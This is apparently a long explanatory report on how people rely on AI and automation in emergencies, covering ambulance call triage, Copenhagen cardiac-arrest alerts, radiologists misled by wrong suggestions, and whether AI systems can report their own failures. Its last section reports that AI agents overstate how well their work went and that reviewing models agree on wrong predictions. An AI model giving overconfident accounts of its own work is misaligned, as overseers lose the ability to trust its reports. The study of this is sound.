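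A random sample can miss a narrow failure. Suppose the AI misses every urgent call from a district that makes 5 per cent of the city's calls, but works normally elsewhere. Urgent calls would then make up about 2.5 per cent of the list, and three samples in five would contain none. A supervisor who suspects that the AI handles certain calls badly, such as those with a strong accent or a bad line, should check extra calls of that kind and keep the results separate from the random sample.

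Twenty checks at six minutes each take two hours of staff time. While the AI is working normally, the crew has room for only about five calls an hour beyond those marked urgent, so checking 20 would take four hours, and the storm might be over by then. Somebody outside the crew would have to do the checking, or the service would have to check a few calls every hour, so that it has recent results when a storm begins.

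### The valve light at Three Mile Island

A check is useful only if it can give a different result when the system is wrong. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve opened at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to let pressure out of the reactor's cooling system. It should have closed after a few seconds, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped.

A light on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. But the light showed only whether the valve's control mechanism had power. The control system commanded the valve to close by cutting that power, so the light went out whether or not the valve closed. No instrument measured the valve's position directly.

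The operators had other evidence. The pipe beyond the valve was unusually hot, as it would be if water and steam were flowing through it, but the valve had been leaking before the accident and they blamed the leak for the heat. The water level also appeared high in the tank where they measured it, so they cut back the emergency cooling. More than two hours passed before a recently arrived supervisor suspected the valve and the crew closed another one behind it. By then the reactor core was overheating, and about half of it eventually melted.

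None of this equipment was AI, but an AI-run service can easily make the same mistake. Suppose a call-taker doubts a label and reads the AI's transcript of the call. If the AI misheard "he's not breathing" as "he's now breathing", the transcript will support the wrong label. Listening to the recording or ringing the caller back would expose the error. An ambulance crew's report from the scene is better still, though it comes late.

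A second AI provides an independent check only if it doesn't share the fault. If it reads the same transcript or uses the same underlying model, its agreement may add almost nothing. People still find agreement persuasive. Gor and colleagues report that in the trivia tournaments, when one of the two AIs agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5 per cent of the time.

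The same reasoning applies to a system's reports on its own health. A status page that shows "all services running" may mean only that the programs are responding, and a program that is mislabelling calls will still respond. Before a crisis, an operator should ask what each indicator measures and whether it would change if the thing it describes failed.

### Confidence figures, explanations and warnings

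Many systems show a confidence figure beside each diagnosis. Even accurate figures may not improve decisions. In a 2020 experiment, Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found that such figures brought people's trust closer to the AI's real performance on each case but didn't make the final decisions more accurate. When the figure is low, people have reason to rely on their own judgment, but this helps only if they have information the AI lacks.

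Confidence figures from different systems are also hard to compare. On one trivia question, an AI that was 93 per cent confident gave the wrong answer while another, at 87 per cent, was right. Gor and colleagues found that when teams chose between answers by confidence, they were right 52.3 per cent of the time. Teams seldom chose this way, so the figure comes from few decisions. Still, a control room that buys AI from two suppliers should not assume that 90 per cent confidence means the same thing from both.

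Explanations tend to make people follow advice more, whether or not the advice is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But they did not measurably help people tell good advice from bad. When the AI was wrong, participants overrode it 37.7 per cent of the time with explanations and 40.0 per cent without, a difference that could be due to chance.

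*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a sharper trade-off. People shown examples of similar cases switched to correct advice more often than people shown only the features the AI had used, but they kept their own correct answers less often than people given no explanation. This is a bad trade for a service where silent failure is a concern, although the estimates are imprecise and the fall in how often people kept correct answers could be anywhere from 1 to 25 per cent.

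Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, argue that the field should largely give up explaining opaque models after the fact and instead have experts verify the models' outputs. The valve light case fits this view, since measuring the valve would have helped more than any explanation of why the light was off. But verification takes time that call-takers don't have in a storm.

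An explanation can at least make a diagnosis quicker to check. In the trivia tournaments, explanations that cited particular clues in the question helped teams abandon wrong answers 12 per cent more often. Players also tended to trust explanations that contained quotations or repeated the question's wording, although sound reasoning was a better sign that the answer was right. A useful explanation for a call-taker might therefore be a link to the ten seconds of audio in which the caller described the pain.

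Warnings about a system's limitations have a modest effect. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. They first told one group that blurring or rotating a picture could change the AI's answer. Compared with giving people little information, this warning affected how they judged individual cases but not their general trust in the system. Which cases people saw mattered much more than anything they were told beforehand.

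People's trust also didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because nobody told them which assessments had been right. Similarly, a call-taker who never hears what the ambulance crew found could handle thousands of calls without learning when the AI tends to fail. The study measured ratings, not decisions, so it can't show whether the warning would have led anyone to reject a wrong assessment.

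### Making people commit first

The most promising aid is to make people think before they see the advice. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three ways to do this with 199 people, who chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise their choice. Others saw the suggestion only if they asked for it, and others had to wait half a minute for it.

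These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing only the suggestion and an explanation, but they didn't eliminate it. They were unpopular, and participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others, so the designs may be least useful to the staff who are most prone to overreliance.

Later research broadly supports the idea. Raees and Papangelis list such designs and second opinions among the few aids that improved appropriate reliance. They list explanations based on examples or features, and displays of the AI's uncertainty, as having no effect. Each list rests on only a few experiments, and hardly any of those involved professionals.

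The extra time could be unmanageable in a crisis. If a call normally takes six minutes, handling the invented crew's 60 calls an hour takes six people working without a break. Adding half a minute to each call would cut their capacity to about 55 an hour, roughly the number the AI marks as urgent when it is working normally. The crew would have no time left for checks or for a sudden rise in calls.

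Committing first also gives people an answer to defend, and the trivia teams stuck to their wrong answers when one AI agreed with them. A service could limit both problems by choosing only one call in ten at random and hiding the AI's label until the call-taker has judged the call. This would take about three minutes an hour, keep the crew in practice, and produce a steady record of how often people and the AI disagree. The sample would have to include calls from the "can wait" list to catch a silent failure. Nobody seems to have tested this in an emergency control room.

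### Giving up on a good system after one mistake

People can also lose trust too easily. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes in its forecasts were less willing to use it than people who hadn't, even if they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. People lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

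People can lose trust in human experts in a similar way. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people plan their courses with a simulated academic adviser. When the adviser overlooked an invalid choice, participants trusted the adviser less, even though the mistake was always corrected before the end. When an AI caught the mistake, their trust in the AI didn't increase. So a system may lose trust when it makes a visible error but gain little trust for the errors it prevents.

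An especially silly mistake can do the most damage to trust. During one trivia match, an AI heard the words "a large-headed man with a multi-colored top hat" and answered Willy Wonka with 90 per cent confidence, when the correct answer was Christ. The team immediately asked to mute that AI, which stopped it from answering on its own for the rest of the game.

Gor and colleagues estimate that muting an AI gained points for eight of the nine teams, but the timing was usually wrong. Teams muted later than the ideal moment in 73 per cent of cases and too early in 18 per cent. Overreliance was therefore more common, but when teams muted an AI too early, they lost its help for almost ten questions in a 20-question game.

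In the ambulance service, the mistakes that people notice may not show whether the AI is failing. It wrongly marks about ten harmless calls an hour as urgent whether it is working normally or failing silently, so a call-taker's third false alarm is not a sign of failure. The crew sees all these mistakes because it answers the calls. During a failure, the AI wrongly puts more emergencies in the "can wait" list, which the crew hardly ever opens.

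Explaining why a system might err can keep people from losing trust in it after they see it make mistakes, but may also lead them to trust it too much. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues reported in 2003 that people who saw an automated aid make mistakes came to distrust it even when it was reliable, unless they knew why it might err. People who knew why trusted and relied on the aid more, even when it didn't deserve it.

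An AI that the crew no longer trusts can still be worth using. In the storm, a failing AI marks about 34 of the 48 urgent calls correctly each hour, and the crew would find one more by checking the "can wait" list at random in its spare time. If the crew turned the AI off and answered calls at random, it would reach only 12 urgent calls an hour. Even a supervisor who is certain that the AI is failing should keep using the urgent list, call in more people to work through the "can wait" list, and switch the AI off only when the service has a better way to sort the calls.

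## How do people in emergencies treat a machine's diagnosis?

People in emergencies sometimes ignore a machine's correct diagnosis and sometimes follow a wrong one. In Copenhagen, dispatchers recognised about as many cardiac arrests with an AI's warnings as without them. In a staged fire at an American university, people followed a robot that had guided some of them poorly a few minutes earlier. Doctors have also accepted deliberately wrong advice in several experiments. None of these people was taking over a service, but their behaviour gives some idea of how the crew in the invented city might treat the AI's labels.

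### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

In a cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping blood, and a bystander can keep some blood moving by pressing on the patient's chest. A dispatcher can explain how over the phone, but only after recognising the arrest. Dispatchers fail to recognise up to a quarter of arrests during the first call, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, a 2025 review.

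Copenhagen's emergency medical service has a machine-learning model that listens to calls and recalculates every second how likely it is that the patient is in cardiac arrest. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues tested it on live calls between September 2018 and December 2019 (*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, 2021). When the probability passed a set threshold, a program randomly assigned the call to one of two groups. In one group, an alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen, while in the other the system recorded the alert but kept it hidden. The dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, they had to send an ambulance and a doctor's vehicle immediately.

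The researchers then compared 654 confirmed arrests that the model had flagged. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1 per cent) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5 per cent) when they didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. They took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups, although the alerts appeared about 20 seconds before that on average. They started instructions for chest compressions about equally often, in 64.8 per cent of calls when they saw the alert and 61.9 per cent when they didn't.

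Across all the calls it processed, the model detected 85.0 per cent of 1,110 cardiac arrests, while dispatchers recognised 77.5 per cent.

This doesn't prove that the alerts were useless, because by a rough calculation the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 percentage points to a gain of about 7. Blomberg and colleagues planned the trial to detect a gain of 10 points, but dispatchers without alerts missed only 9.5 per cent of the flagged arrests, so even perfect use of the alerts could not have produced such a gain. Dispatchers also did much better on the arrests in the trial than on arrests in general. This may be partly because the trial left out some kinds of call, but the model probably also tended to flag arrests that people find easy to recognise.

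### Why the alerts changed so few decisions

Most of the alerts were false, because cardiac arrests are rare. In 10,000 calls to the Copenhagen service there are about 66 arrests, and the model flags 56 of them. It wrongly flags only 2.6 per cent of the other calls, but that makes 258 false alarms. So

share of alerts that are real = 56 ÷ (56 + 258) = 18 per cent

When dispatchers themselves suspected a cardiac arrest, they were right 56 per cent of the time, so they were sensible to want more evidence before acting on the machine's alert.

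Dispatchers could usually get evidence of a cardiac arrest by asking whether the patient was awake and breathing normally, and many would have been asking already. The machine's alert seems to have added little to these questions. Dispatchers who saw it recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds later, while those who didn't see it took 22 seconds from the moment it would have appeared. The alert also gave no reasons, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out, so a dispatcher couldn't see which of the caller's words had triggered it.

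Dispatchers might still have done better to act on every alert. Across both groups, this would have identified 54 more arrests but required 1,519 more full emergency responses, or 28 for each extra arrest, and raised the number of ambulances sent by 2.7 per cent. On an ordinary day, starting chest compressions sooner seems worth the extra responses, which suggests that the dispatchers relied on the model too little. But when every ambulance is busy, 28 unnecessary responses could lead to someone else's death. Blomberg and colleagues think that the model needs to produce fewer false alarms, and that they should have given the dispatchers more training in how to use it.

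The trial can't show whether dispatchers also relied on the model too much. It compared only arrests that the model had flagged, and the model missed about 167 others. If dispatchers had started to take the absence of an alert as reassurance, they would have done worse on those calls. But none of those calls came with an alert, so the trial had no comparison group for them.

The servers were also too small, and the model processed only three-quarters of the calls. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers didn't tell dispatchers whether the model was running on a given call. A blank screen could mean that the model had found nothing or that it wasn't running. FirstEnergy's operators had a similar problem, since they couldn't tell whether the grid was normal or their alarm had failed.

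### What later work on emergency crews adds

The 2025 review gives a more optimistic account than the trial. It says that services around the world have adopted AI for dispatchers, but it credits improved survival to AI, drones that deliver defibrillators and apps that alert nearby volunteers all together, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the AI. It also cites an earlier analysis that ran a model on recordings of 108,607 Copenhagen calls. Such a study can measure how many cardiac arrests a model detects, but not whether dispatchers would believe it.

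Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 ambulance clinicians across the United States for *From 911 to Hospital*. The clinicians thought AI could help with sorting patients, coordinating teams and training, but they worried that it would be unreliable, miss the context of a scene, reduce their autonomy and slow them down. Many of them had not used such tools, so their opinions are weak evidence of how crews would respond to an actual alert.

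The research that Hou and colleagues review suggests that stress can make people either reject a correct solution or fall back on a rule of thumb, such as following whatever is on the screen. Vicki LeBlanc and colleagues found that paramedics under high stress in a simulated heart emergency still completed well-rehearsed checklist steps, but communicated less well and remembered less of the case afterwards. An alert that prompts a rehearsed step, such as asking about breathing, may therefore work better in a crisis than one that calls for a fresh judgment.

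### The robot in the smoke

The best-known case of people trusting a machine too much in an emergency is an experiment by Paul Robinette's team at Georgia Tech. Volunteers, most of them students, followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, where they filled in a survey. For some of them, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled there. The team then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off a fire alarm. Volunteers who opened the door saw the robot pointing towards an exit at the back of the building rather than the marked doorway they had come in through.

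*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) reports that all 26 people in its main experiment followed a robot during a simulated emergency, even though half of them had already seen it guide them badly. A hidden researcher, not an AI, steered the robot, according to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, so the result shows how people treat a machine that they believe is guiding them.

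Other accounts give different totals. According to R&D World, Robinette said that 37 of 42 participants followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. The 42 presumably include 16 people from smaller follow-up studies of other kinds of failure, in which case 11 of those 16 followed the robot. In one follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most people still didn't leave the way they had come in.

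### Was it unreasonable to follow?

The participants may not have believed the fire was real. Wagner, a member of the team, largely accepts this objection in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021). He writes that people know they are taking part in an experiment, and that it is difficult to stage an emergency that is convincing, safe and acceptable to an ethics board. A student who suspects the smoke is fake may follow the robot just to be cooperative. Wagner also mentions another group's trial, in which only about 12 per cent of evacuees followed a physical robot.

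Online experiments have also given less alarming results. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), people had to find their way out of a virtual maze twice, and chose each time whether to use a robot guide. When the robot performed badly, people's reported trust fell by 53 per cent, and those who reported less trust were much less likely to choose it again.

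In a later virtual evacuation that Wagner describes, 75 per cent of people followed a robot that offered to lead them to an exit. The share fell to 60 per cent if the robot had already made a mistake, 45 per cent if a crowd was running the other way, and under 12 per cent if people had seen both. These people weighed the robot's record against the other evidence, which is roughly what a designer would want an operator to do.

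*The Development of Overtrust* suggests one explanation for the gap between the two settings: people who feel in real danger may trust a faulty robot more because they shift responsibility for their safety onto it. But the experiments also differ in what the robot had done badly. In the maze, it had failed at the job people were choosing it for, whereas in the building it had struggled to find a conference room, which is weak evidence about whether it could find a fire exit.

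Following the robot may also have been a sound decision. The hallway that led to the marked exit was full of smoke, and somebody had apparently installed the robot for this situation. Many participants said afterwards that they thought it knew more than they did. A real evacuation robot might well have information that a printed sign can't show, such as a blocked staircase. This defence is fairly convincing for the main experiment but not for the dark room, where people could see that the advice made no sense. The dark room results are therefore better evidence of overreliance, although they come from only a few people.

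### Doctors who received wrong advice

Studies of doctors are easier to interpret, because the researchers know which advice is wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 paper by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, studied radiologists reading breast X-rays. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes the method. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 images looked on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to win the radiologists' confidence. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

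Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of the images correctly when the machine's suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3 to 24.8 per cent among moderately experienced readers, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced readers. Experience helped somewhat, but even very experienced readers rated most of the images incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong.

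*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study, compared how nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, with and without an AI. On scans where the AI had flagged something harmless, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. Each group was too small to show that experts are immune to automation bias, and the radiologists in the mammography study were affected by it.

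An AI can also do harm by missing something. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking study in which the share of cancers that readers found fell from 71 to 39 per cent when the AI had wrongly given no warning. The readers looked at the cancers less often and for less time. Although they examine images for a living, they made the same error of omission as the participants in Skitka's flight simulator. The Copenhagen trial could not detect this kind of error.

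Language models can mislead doctors in the same way. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomised trial in Pakistan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results. Forty-four doctors worked through six written cases in 75 minutes. All of them had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual sources. Half of them received sound recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with errors that the researchers had planted in three of the six cases.

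The doctors given sound advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3 per cent. The gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the loss on each of those cases was about twice as large. Because the researchers wrote the errors, the result reflects how doctors respond to wrong advice. A better model should make fewer errors, but it would not change that response.

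### Separating the harm from the benefit

Neither the mammography study nor the trial in Pakistan included doctors working without any AI. They compare wrong advice with right advice, so the gap combines the harm done by one with the help given by the other. A manager deciding whether to install a system needs the two separately:

net effect = share of advice that is right × gain from right advice − share that is wrong × loss from wrong advice

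If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 65 per cent of the images correctly on their own (an invented figure), right suggestions raised their accuracy by 15 points, to about 80 per cent, and wrong ones lowered it by 45 points, to about 20 per cent. On these figures, the AI would improve their accuracy by 12 points overall if 5 per cent of its suggestions were wrong, but reduce it by 3 points if 30 per cent were wrong, as in the experiment. The overall benefit would disappear once a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, and the AI's error rate could exceed that level during a storm.

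*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation that compared the decisions of 223 health professionals with and without advice. Correct advice made them ten times as likely to decide correctly, though this figure probably refers to the odds rather than the probability. Wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without help.

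Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. In a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 doctors diagnosed up to six written cases, either with a language model and their usual sources or with the usual sources alone. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, which is no clear difference. The model working alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had the model missed most of the improvement it could have given them.

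Later trials have found somewhat larger benefits. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) mentions a modest improvement in one of them, and suggests that language models may help doctors more if the doctors have been trained in AI. But the doctors in Pakistan had such training and still accepted planted errors. Training may lead doctors to use a model more, so that they benefit from more of its correct answers but are also harmed by more of its mistakes.

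| Study | People and task | Comparison | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blomberg and colleagues | Dispatchers, 654 cardiac arrests on live calls | AI alert shown or hidden | 93.1% recognised with the alert, 90.5% without | Covers only arrests that the AI flagged |
| *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* | 26 volunteers in a staged fire | Robot had guided them well or badly | All followed it | Staged emergency, and a person steered the robot |
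| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists, 50 breast X-rays | Right or wrong suggestions | Correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% (least experienced) and from 82.3% to 45.5% (most experienced) | Simulated AI, nobody worked without it |
| *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* | 9 readers, 20 brain scans | With or without the AI's false marks | Scans judged unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% (least experienced), no change (most experienced) | Very small groups |
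| Qazi and colleagues | 44 doctors, 6 written cases | Sound advice, or errors in half the cases | 84.9% with sound advice, 73.3% with errors | Nobody worked without AI |
| Goh and colleagues | 50 doctors, up to 6 written cases | With or without a language model | 76% with it, 74% without | Written cases, no live patients |

### Why some people follow and others don't

Time pressure probably strengthens whatever habit people already have of following or resisting a machine's advice. There is some evidence that it leads to overreliance. Hou and colleagues cite studies in which people relied more on an AI if they had little time to look at a case before its advice arrived, and less blindly if they had enough time to think afterwards. But the Copenhagen dispatchers were under more real time pressure than anyone else in the table, and they were the least inclined to follow the machine's advice.

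People's experience with the machine seems to matter more. The radiologists saw ten correct suggestions in a row before the first wrong one, while the dispatchers worked with a model whose alerts were false more than four times out of five. It was reasonable for the radiologists to learn to trust the machine and for the dispatchers to learn to doubt it, but these habits served them badly when a suggestion was wrong or an alert was correct. This doesn't explain why people in the staged fire followed the robot after it had failed, unless they thought its earlier mistake had nothing to do with fires.

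The consequences of a false alarm also made dispatchers in Copenhagen less willing to accept an alert. Accepting one meant sending a doctor's vehicle, which the dispatcher would have to justify if nothing was wrong. A radiologist who accepted a suggestion in an experiment, or a volunteer who walked to the back of a building, gave up almost nothing.

Whether people form their own opinion before seeing the machine's also makes a difference. A dispatcher is already talking to the caller and forming an opinion when the alert appears, whereas the radiologists saw the suggestion as they rated the image. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a 2025 study of rare blood diseases, doctors gave their own answer before they saw a language model's. When the model's answer was biased, the doctors' answers often stayed the same, but some got worse, and showing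 them the model's reasoning didn't help. Already having an opinion may also be why the dispatchers gained so little from correct alerts.

In both imaging studies, experienced readers were less likely to be misled by the machine, most likely because experts have stronger opinions of their own. Experience can also make people slow to accept help. The doctors in Goh's trial had a median of three years in practice, and they ignored much of the information they could have got from the model.

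The most important factor may be whether people can check the advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify. A dispatcher can test an alert with one question to the caller, and the New Orleans 911 tool similarly asks callers whether they are ringing about a known crash. A radiologist who doubts a suggestion can only look again at the same image, and a person in a smoky building can't test an exit without walking to it. No trial in the table varied only this factor, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

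### One patient at a time

In all these studies, people judged one case at a time while doing their usual job. Dispatchers in Copenhagen answered every call, with or without an alert. In the invented city, the AI's labels determine which callers the crew never speaks to. A dispatcher can correct a false alert by asking about the patient's breathing, but the crew can't ask a caller who is still in the queue. The Copenhagen dispatchers' caution is therefore little reason to expect an overloaded crew to be as cautious.

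The percentages don't apply to a failing service either. Researchers chose how often the suggestions would be wrong, 30 per cent of the time in one experiment and in half the cases in another, and they spread the errors over unrelated cases. When a service fails, many errors may have the same cause, such as a noisy phone line, so an operator who finds one can look for others like it. A radiologist moving on to the next patient's image had no reason to do that.

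The participants also had no backlog to clear and no controls to learn, and the AI had not been doing their work beforehand. The studies therefore can't measure takeover time or the kind of skill loss that researchers suspect in colonoscopy. The people in the staged fire were not staff and were looking after only themselves. A trained operator responsible for other people's lives might be more suspicious of a robot, or more eager to have its orders as a justification afterwards.

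The advice in these studies was about a patient or a way out of a building. An operator taking over a failing service also needs to know what is wrong with the machine, and may have only the machine's own diagnosis. A call-taker can check a label by ringing the patient back, but that won't verify a message such as "transcription fault, labels unaffected". People who have learned to doubt an AI's assessment of a caller may still believe its reports about itself, because they assume it has better access to its own workings than they do.

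## Can an AI system tell people that it is failing?

AI systems can sometimes report their own failures, but they miss many, often name the wrong cause, and tend to overstate how well a job has gone. An operator is partly right to assume that a system has better access to its own workings than the operator does. Researchers have found signals inside language models that track the chance of a correct answer, but the models' stated confidence often doesn't match those signals.

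To give a useful warning, an AI system must detect that something is wrong, diagnose the cause, and report accurately what it has found. In the invented city, the AI would have to detect that its labels had become less accurate, trace this to noise on the phone lines, and send the supervisor a message that clearly stated its uncertainty. A system can do one of these things without the others. The flight-plan program at NATS detected a fault and raised an alarm, but its log didn't identify the plan responsible.

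Detecting a fault tends to be easier than diagnosing it. Microsoft's *Leaderboard* for AIOpsLab, a test of AI agents that look after cloud services, scores the two separately. An agent called FLASH, built on GPT-4, detected every fault but found the faulty part in only 46 per cent of cases and the correct cause in 36 per cent. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so newer models may do much better.

An AI system cannot detect some of its own failures. If a model reads only a transcript that records someone's words incorrectly, nothing in its input indicates that its label may be wrong, however good the model is at judging its own answers.

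### What a confidence figure should mean

Confidence figures are well calibrated if they match how often the system is right. Of all the labels marked 80 per cent, about 80 per cent should be correct. To measure calibration, researchers sort answers into groups by stated confidence and calculate:

calibration error = average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each group

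Suppose the ambulance AI is failing silently in the storm. In one hour it gets 24 of its 240 labels wrong, but its confidence figures are the same as on an ordinary evening.

| Stated confidence | Labels | Right | Actual accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 200 | 184 | 92% | 6 points |
| 80% | 40 | 32 | 80% | none |

The calibration error is (200 × 6 + 40 × 0) ÷ 240, or only 5 percentage points, but 14 of the 24 wrong labels are emergencies marked "can wait".

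Besides being well calibrated, confidence figures have to discriminate, which means being higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A system that put 90 per cent on every label would have a calibration error of zero in this storm, but its figures wouldn't help the supervisor decide which labels to check. Researchers often measure discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The figures in the table score 0.59. Checking the 40 least confident labels would uncover 8 errors, compared with about 4 in a random 40, but 16 errors would remain among the labels marked 98 per cent.

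*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites a 2024 study of 30 combinations of models and tasks, which found an average AUROC of 0.79. AUROC measures how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The paper also gives an example of the effect of weak separation, in which a model with well-calibrated confidence gives wrong answers 25 per cent of the time. To reduce the error rate to 5 per cent by withholding doubtful answers, the model has to withhold more than half of its correct ones. With 240 calls an hour, the same trade-off would send more than 145 calls to a crew that can answer 60.

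### How well do language models judge themselves?

Language models can state their confidence in words or numbers, but they are usually overconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models with the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome. The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.90 at 95 per cent confidence and 0.36 at 60 per cent. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than random guessing with correctly stated odds. A buyer therefore can't infer good calibration from high accuracy.

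Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that the models were most overconfident on difficult tests and underconfident on easy ones. People show the same pattern. A crisis brings more difficult calls, so an emergency service AI that escalates only when its confidence is low may escalate too few of them, while escalating too many simple calls at quieter times.

Training may be partly responsible for language models' overconfidence. Developers often train a language model with a second model that scores its answers, and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that these scoring models give confident answers higher scores whether or not the answers are right. The paper also finds that models are overconfident specifically when they assess their own answers.

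Researchers can improve calibration, but the improvement is less dependable in unfamiliar conditions. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics problems to give better confidence figures before and after reasoning. The gains carried over to two sets of general questions, although the figures still didn't fully match accuracy. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) tested separate programs that estimate whether a model is right, some by reading its internal activity. These improved calibration on familiar kinds of task, but not consistently on programming and factual questions outside their training. A storm that distorts the calls could therefore also make the confidence figures less reliable.

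The internal signals are still promising. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a pattern of activity inside models that tracked their accuracy well, and a second, almost unrelated pattern that tracked their stated confidence. Adjusting the second to match the first reduced calibration error. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) found that internal activity predicted an agent's success at a programming task better than its visible output did. They used fairly small models. An ambulance service that rents a large model over the internet would normally need the vendor to provide a monitor for these signals.

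Even a model with good internal estimates can mislead people through the way it words its answers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with how confident people were in the models after reading their explanations. People's confidence was further from the models' actual accuracy than the models' confidence was. The gap narrowed substantially when the researchers chose explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence. So a control room could benefit from a system that writes words like "probably" only when they match the model's confidence, even if the underlying model stays the same.

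### When agents judge their own work

An AI that runs a service takes many steps, and a task can succeed even if one step is doubtful. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) therefore defines an agent's confidence at each step as the probability that the whole task will succeed, given everything that has happened so far. That probability is close to what an operator needs to know to decide whether to step in.

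Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three models on 100 difficult programming tasks. One copy of each model wrote a fix, and a second copy reviewed it and estimated the chance that the fix worked.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

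Newer models have since replaced all three, so these figures shouldn't be taken as current error rates, though newer models may still make the same kinds of errors in their estimates. Reviewers that could see the finished fix were slightly worse at telling good work from bad than reviewers that saw only the task, perhaps because a tidy-looking fix was reassuring. With only 100 tasks, this difference could be due to chance.

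The researchers also asked for estimates during the tasks. Confidence fell over the course of 97 per cent of Claude's tasks and 71 per cent of GPT's, but it fell by about as much in successful tasks as in failed ones. An operator who treated falling confidence as a warning would have interrupted successful tasks nearly as often as failing ones.

When reviewers were asked to look for bugs, the share of failed fixes they rated at least 70 per cent likely to work fell from 72 to 45 per cent. Claude's and Gemini's confidence fell more on bad fixes than on good ones, though the difference could be due to chance. GPT's confidence fell equally on both, so the instruction did not help it tell them apart. The instruction also raised the cost of a review from 23 to 52 cents.

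Agreement between models was a poor safeguard against error. When the three models predicted the outcome before work began, they agreed on 87 per cent of tasks, but only 13 per cent of those predictions were right. A supervisor who asks three AIs whether another is failing could easily get a confident wrong answer from all three.

### Can AI agents find the cause of a fault?

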